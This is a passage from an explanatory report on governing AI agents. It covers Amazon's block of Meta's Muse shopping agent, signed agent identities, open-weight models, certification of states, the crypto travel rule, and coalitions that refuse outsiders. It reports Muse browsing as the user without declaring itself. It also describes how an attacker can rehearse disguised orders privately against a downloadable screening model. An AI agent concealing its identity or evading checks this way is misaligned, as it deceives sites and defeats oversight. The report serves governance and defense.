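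The two accounts of the passwords are compatible, because Meta can store a customer's password where the model cannot read it and Amazon can still object to Meta holding it at all. Amazon has no way to inspect the storage, so it would have to rely on Meta's description of it. Meta declined to comment on Amazon's specific claims when Reuters asked, according to *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026).

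The evidence on identification favours Amazon. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Meta's engineers wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". In *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, Loosemore (2026) describes a small test with a site he built for looking up rubbish collection dates. Muse did not declare itself, and it used the pages meant for people instead of the site's MCP server for agents.

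Amazon also has a commercial reason for the block. An agent that goes straight to a product skips the advertisements, which bring Amazon $68.6 billion a year (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Its safety objections could be sincere and still protect that income. In its favour, Amazon says its own tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out (Digital Trends, *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*).

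The two companies have since held several rounds of talks. As of 25 November they had not reached a deal, and the main issues were search results and advertising. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has not ruled out admitting outside agents but wants a "fair exchange of value". Amazon was still blocking them when Reuters published its test on 30 November.

#### What the law gives Amazon

Amazon's terms bind the shopper who opened the account, not Meta. Amazon could close the account or sue the shopper, but a shop would not want to do either to its own customer.

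Hacking law has been little help so far. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an order that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) explains that the judges treated the agent as a tool and the user as the person who accessed Amazon's site. They did so partly because the agent ran in the user's own browser and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

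Muse's browser runs on a cloud computer that does contact Amazon's servers, so a court could rule differently. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them, and Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

### Why a self-declared label proves little

Any program can send the text "Agent/Muse", including one that steals card numbers. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* calls such labels "easily spoofed". Infosecurity Magazine compares Amazon's rule to asking visitors to state their names at a door that nobody is watching. The site cannot distinguish an agent that gives its own name from an impostor that gives someone else's.

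Signatures offer partial protection against impersonation. In the scheme Google is testing, the agent's operator signs its requests with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with a matching public key. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports findings by the bot-detection company DataDome that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it. Few Muse requests were signed at the end of October, so a site could not assume that an unsigned visitor claiming to be Muse was a fake.

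Even with a complete set of signatures, Amazon could verify only that a request came from Meta's agent. It would need a signed grant, as in the third view, to establish what the shopper had authorised.

A signature also does not expose an agent that claims to be human. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* describes software that infers Muse's presence from its behaviour and marks the agent's identity as "unknown". Fingerprint sells this software, and the page gives no error rates. A site that relied on such inferences would turn away some people who browse in unusual ways.

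Labels therefore depend on agents having a reason to carry them, and Amazon currently discourages it. In its robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, Amazon asks 99 named agents to stay off the whole site. An agent that identifies itself loses access at once, while one that doesn't may shop until Amazon detects it. A shop that wanted honest labels could let identified agents do some things, such as view product pages and place small prepaid orders.

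### An undeclared agent at the hospitals' supplier

Suppose a nurse at the Singapore hospital asks a personal shopping agent to reorder gloves on the supplier's website using the hospital's login. The supplier's system records the agent as an ordinary customer.

The agent's developer may have protected the nurse quite well, with an approval screen and hidden passwords, but it has never heard of limit A. A central register of agents would not list this one, and the purchasing group's agreement doesn't cover the agent because it was never admitted.

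The register of commitments still works against undeclared agents as long as it counts every order on a hospital's account, whoever or whatever placed it. An order that would take the total above $90,000 fails even if nobody knows that an agent sent it. Similarly, a website form with no free-text box prevents an undeclared agent from passing on a patient's name. These limits apply to the action, so they work without anyone identifying the agent. Rules that apply only to certain agents, such as a lower cap for newly admitted ones, fail as soon as an agent passes for a person.

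### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy. Most of the controls in the first two views assume that the model stays on its developer's servers.

| Control | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a user | The developer closes the account | The copy keeps running |
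| Monitoring for misuse | The developer's software reads each request | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to monitor it |
| Built-in refusals | The developer limits who can retrain the model | The user can retrain the copy to remove them |
| Fixing a fault | The developer updates the model for everyone | Users have to install the new version |
| Government order to one company | Can end access worldwide, as with Fable 5 | Can stop official downloads but not existing copies |

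Hosting companies can also enforce boundaries by closing accounts. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes of memory, so most people who want to run one have to rent machines. A model with 27 billion weights, the size of the one that did the final review in OpenAgentFlow, needs only about 13.5 gigabytes, so it can run on a good gaming computer without a hosting company.

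How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about three months in October 2025. In late 2024, using different measures, it had estimated about a year. Both figures are averages for general ability, so the lag in a particular skill, such as finding security flaws, could be longer or shorter.

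With downloadable models three months behind, a developer that withholds a dangerous model gives everyone else about that long to prepare before a downloadable model can do the same things. That may be enough time to fix a known flaw in an ordering system, but it is far too little to negotiate a treaty.

An overseer's best opportunity therefore comes before release. Biometric Update describes a proposal by Federico Fusco that would require developers to confidentially notify a regulator about models with serious cyber abilities and foreseeable exposure, followed by a risk assessment and restricted access. Limiting the duty to those models matters because broader requirements would burden small developers and delay legitimate security research. The proposal would do nothing about a developer who ignored the requirement and released the weights.

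Open-weight models also have safety advantages. Hugging Face used one to analyse the July intrusion after commercial models refused to do it. A hospital that ran its purchasing agent with an open-weight model on its own computers would not have to send patient data to a model company, and no foreign government could suspend the agent overnight.

#### Checks at the receiving end

The supplier can still refuse an order from a downloaded model. It can require a signed grant from the hospital, compare the amount with the remaining budget, and ship only to addresses on file, all without knowing which model placed the order. The supplier should therefore ask which organisation is responsible for the agent, because a purchasing group can suspend a hospital even when nobody can recall its model.

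Checks at the receiving end are weaker when they rely on a language model. If the supplier screens orders with an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model, try thousands of disguised orders in private, and send only the one that worked. Suspending an agent after several refusals helps against repeated guessing, but it would not help here because the supplier never receives the failed attempts. A program that compares $95,000 with $90,000 doesn't have this weakness, because practice doesn't change the result.

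These checks also protect only the services that use them. An agent running on a downloaded model could have got into the Medicare statistics portal too, and in that case no company would have found the intrusion in its logs and written to Services Australia.

### States that decline common rules

With the United States and China outside the Call for Control, its signatories need some way to influence developers they cannot regulate. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose one called jurisdictional certification. It would work in four steps:

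1. Participating states create an international organisation that sets minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation assesses whether each state's own regulators apply those standards. It certifies the state, not its companies.
3. Members refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
4. Members may also refuse to sell uncertified states what they need to build AI, such as specialised chips.

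Aviation has a similar arrangement. The United States rates other countries' aviation regulators, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add new U.S. routes. An international body that certifies states stays small because national regulators do the inspections, and companies don't have to show trade secrets to foreign inspectors.

The pressure on outsiders to join depends on how much of the market the members control. Suppose a developer makes $50 million a year in profit worldwide, and meeting the standard would cost it $10 million. If members account for 30% of its profit, exclusion from their markets would cost it $15 million, so it has reason to want its government to join. If they account for 10%, it would lose only $5 million and would be better off outside. In this example the threshold is 20%, and each new member brings more developers closer to it.

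Exclusion also hurts the members. Most of the products in the AI Agent Index depend on American models. If the United States stayed uncertified, the German hospital and most other German companies might have to give up their purchasing agents, so the threat of exclusion is not very credible. The members could limit the harm by exempting existing products for a few years or by starting with a narrow category, such as agents that make payments.

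A careful developer in an uncertified country would be shut out along with careless ones. Members could soften this by letting individual foreign companies apply for approval, but they would then have to do the inspections themselves. If the German agent combines software from a certified country with a model from an uncertified one, members also need a rule for whether it counts as an import from either.

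### Lessons from crypto transfers

Cryptocurrency already has a rule that identifying information must accompany a transaction. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has long required banks to send the payer's and recipient's names with wire transfers. In 2019 it extended this "travel rule" to exchanges and other businesses that move crypto for customers. For transfers of $1,000 or more, the sending business must pass on both parties' names and account details, plus further information identifying the sender, and the receiving business must check that the information has arrived.

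The hospitals' signed grants would serve much the same purpose for orders. The FATF also resembles the body that Trager and colleagues propose, because it assesses countries and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. The FATF can't pass laws, so each country has to adopt the rule itself.

In the FATF's June 2025 survey, six years after the travel rule was extended to crypto, 85 of 117 jurisdictions (73%) had passed laws to implement it. A year earlier, 65 of 94 (69%) had. Both counts leave out jurisdictions that prohibit crypto businesses, and they don't measure enforcement.

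The gap is larger for transfers between countries, because the rule has to apply at both ends. If 85 of 117 jurisdictions have it, only about 53% of pairs are covered at both ends (85 × 84 out of 117 × 116). Another 40% are covered at one end and 7% at neither. These shares count every pair equally, but most of the largest financial centres have the rule, so the share of money covered is probably higher.

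Some countries require crypto exchanges to send customer data with transfers, and others do not. Crypto businesses call the resulting problem the "sunrise issue", because the rule, like sunrise, arrives at different times in different places. An exchange in a country with the rule has to send the data to a foreign exchange that may have no legal duty to accept it and no secure system for storing it. The first exchange can refuse the transfer and lose the customer to a less scrupulous rival, or send the money without the data and break its own country's law. Transfers from the foreign exchange arrive with no names attached.

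If Germany required signed grants from January, Singapore from July and Australia a year later, the German hospital's agent would have to either reject the Singapore agent's unsigned requests until July or accept them and defeat the purpose of the requirement. The group could agree on a transitional rule, such as allowing unsigned orders up to $500 until a fixed date. Without that date, Singapore's vendor would have little reason to finish adding support for signed grants.

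The travel rule binds businesses, so it doesn't directly reach two people who pay each other in crypto from wallets on their own computers. A model running on a private machine is outside central controls in much the same way. In both cases, the authorities can act when the outsider deals with a regulated business, for example when someone exchanges the crypto for dollars or an agent places an order.

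Countries stay outside for different reasons, and penalties don't suit every case. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, points out that countries without major AI laboratories are building AI into public services with no say over how its developers design or release it. Some may want to adopt the rules but lack inspectors. Training and shared test results would help them more than a market ban.

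### When the unchecked agent is cheaper

Safety checks cost money, and buyers often can't tell which vendors have paid for them. Economists call the result "adverse selection," in which the worse product drives out the better one.

Suppose a purchasing agent costs its vendor $8,000 a year to supply without checks and $10,000 with them. A hospital would pay up to $9,000 for an unchecked agent and, because the checks prevent $4,000 of mistakes, up to $13,000 for a checked one. If it can't tell them apart and half of those on sale are checked, it will pay up to the average, $11,000. At that price, vendors make $3,000 on an unchecked agent and $1,000 on a checked one, so more vendors enter the market with unchecked agents. Once fewer than a quarter of the agents are checked, the hospital will pay less than $10,000, and the vendors of checked agents will leave, even though the checks prevent mistakes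 worth twice what the checks cost.

Certification can prevent this by letting careful vendors charge more. If a trustworthy certificate costs $500, a checked agent can sell for $10,500. The hospital gains $2,500 by buying it, but at most $1,000 by buying an unchecked agent at $8,000. The certificate has to be hard to forge, and the certifier must not depend on pleasing the vendors who pay it.

This works when the buyer suffers from the mistakes, but in the hospitals' case much of the harm falls on others. Suppose $3,000 of the $4,000 comes from shortages at the other two hospitals and leaks of their patients' data. The checks are then worth only $1,000 to the German hospital and cost it $2,500, so it buys the unchecked agent.

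The remaining remedy is refusal to deal. The other hospitals can exclude uncertified agents from joint purchasing. If the joint discount is worth more than $1,500 a year to the German hospital, the certified agent then becomes the cheaper choice, which gives the hospital a financial reason to avoid harm it would otherwise ignore.

The dispute over Muse is some evidence that refusal works. Meta began signing requests about three weeks after Amazon's block, though it may have planned to do so anyway. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 7 October Meta was also trying to ease retailers' concerns about how Muse accesses their sites.

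Shops that refuse agents risk losing more sales as agents become common. Reuters cites a Salesforce report in which 8% of American shoppers use agents for purchases, and a Global Payments report in which 39% of shoppers in China have done so. The two surveys may not measure quite the same thing, but an American shop that turns agents away now risks few sales, while a Chinese one could lose many to a competitor that lets them in. Shops that want to set conditions for agents have more bargaining power if they act early and together.

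Established companies can also use joint refusal to keep out rivals, and competition authorities may treat it as an illegal boycott. A published standard that any vendor can meet is easier to defend than terms like Amazon's, which let the company exclude agents at its sole discretion.

### What a coalition can protect

A group can protect its members without everyone joining if the harm has to pass through something a member controls. For limit A, that is the hospitals' supplier, because no order takes effect until the supplier accepts it. The group must also be able to verify who belongs, and outsiders must lose more from exclusion than they would spend on meeting the rules. If any of these conditions is missing, refusing to deal with outsiders has little effect.

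Members must also apply the rules about equally well. Suppose nine members each detect 99% of forged certificates and a tenth detects 60%, and all ten accept one another's decisions. An attacker will apply to the tenth and have a 40% chance of being accepted by all ten. Members can reduce this risk by recognising one another's identity checks while each still decides which transactions to allow, as Visa, Mastercard and Ant International plan to do.

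Other harms don't depend on the outsider's admission:

| Harm | Does refusing outsiders stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An unapproved agent orders from the group's supplier | Yes | The supplier has to accept the order |
| The $90,000 total is exceeded | Yes, if the hospitals buy only through the register | Every order passes the same count |
| An agent breaks in with a stolen login | No | The intruder doesn't ask for admission |
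| An outside company passes on patient data it already holds | No | The data has left the members' systems |
| Buyers outside the group cause a glove shortage | No | Everyone buys from the same factories |
| Suppliers outside the group coordinate high prices | Only if the group has another source | Members still need gloves |

The hospitals can reduce the damage from the last four by changing compromised logins quickly, giving outside companies as little patient data as possible, keeping a reserve of gloves and capping the price their agents may pay. These measures protect the members whether or not the outsiders change their behaviour.

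They can also accept warnings from companies they wouldn't trade with, and promise not to penalise an outsider for reporting its own agent's mistake.
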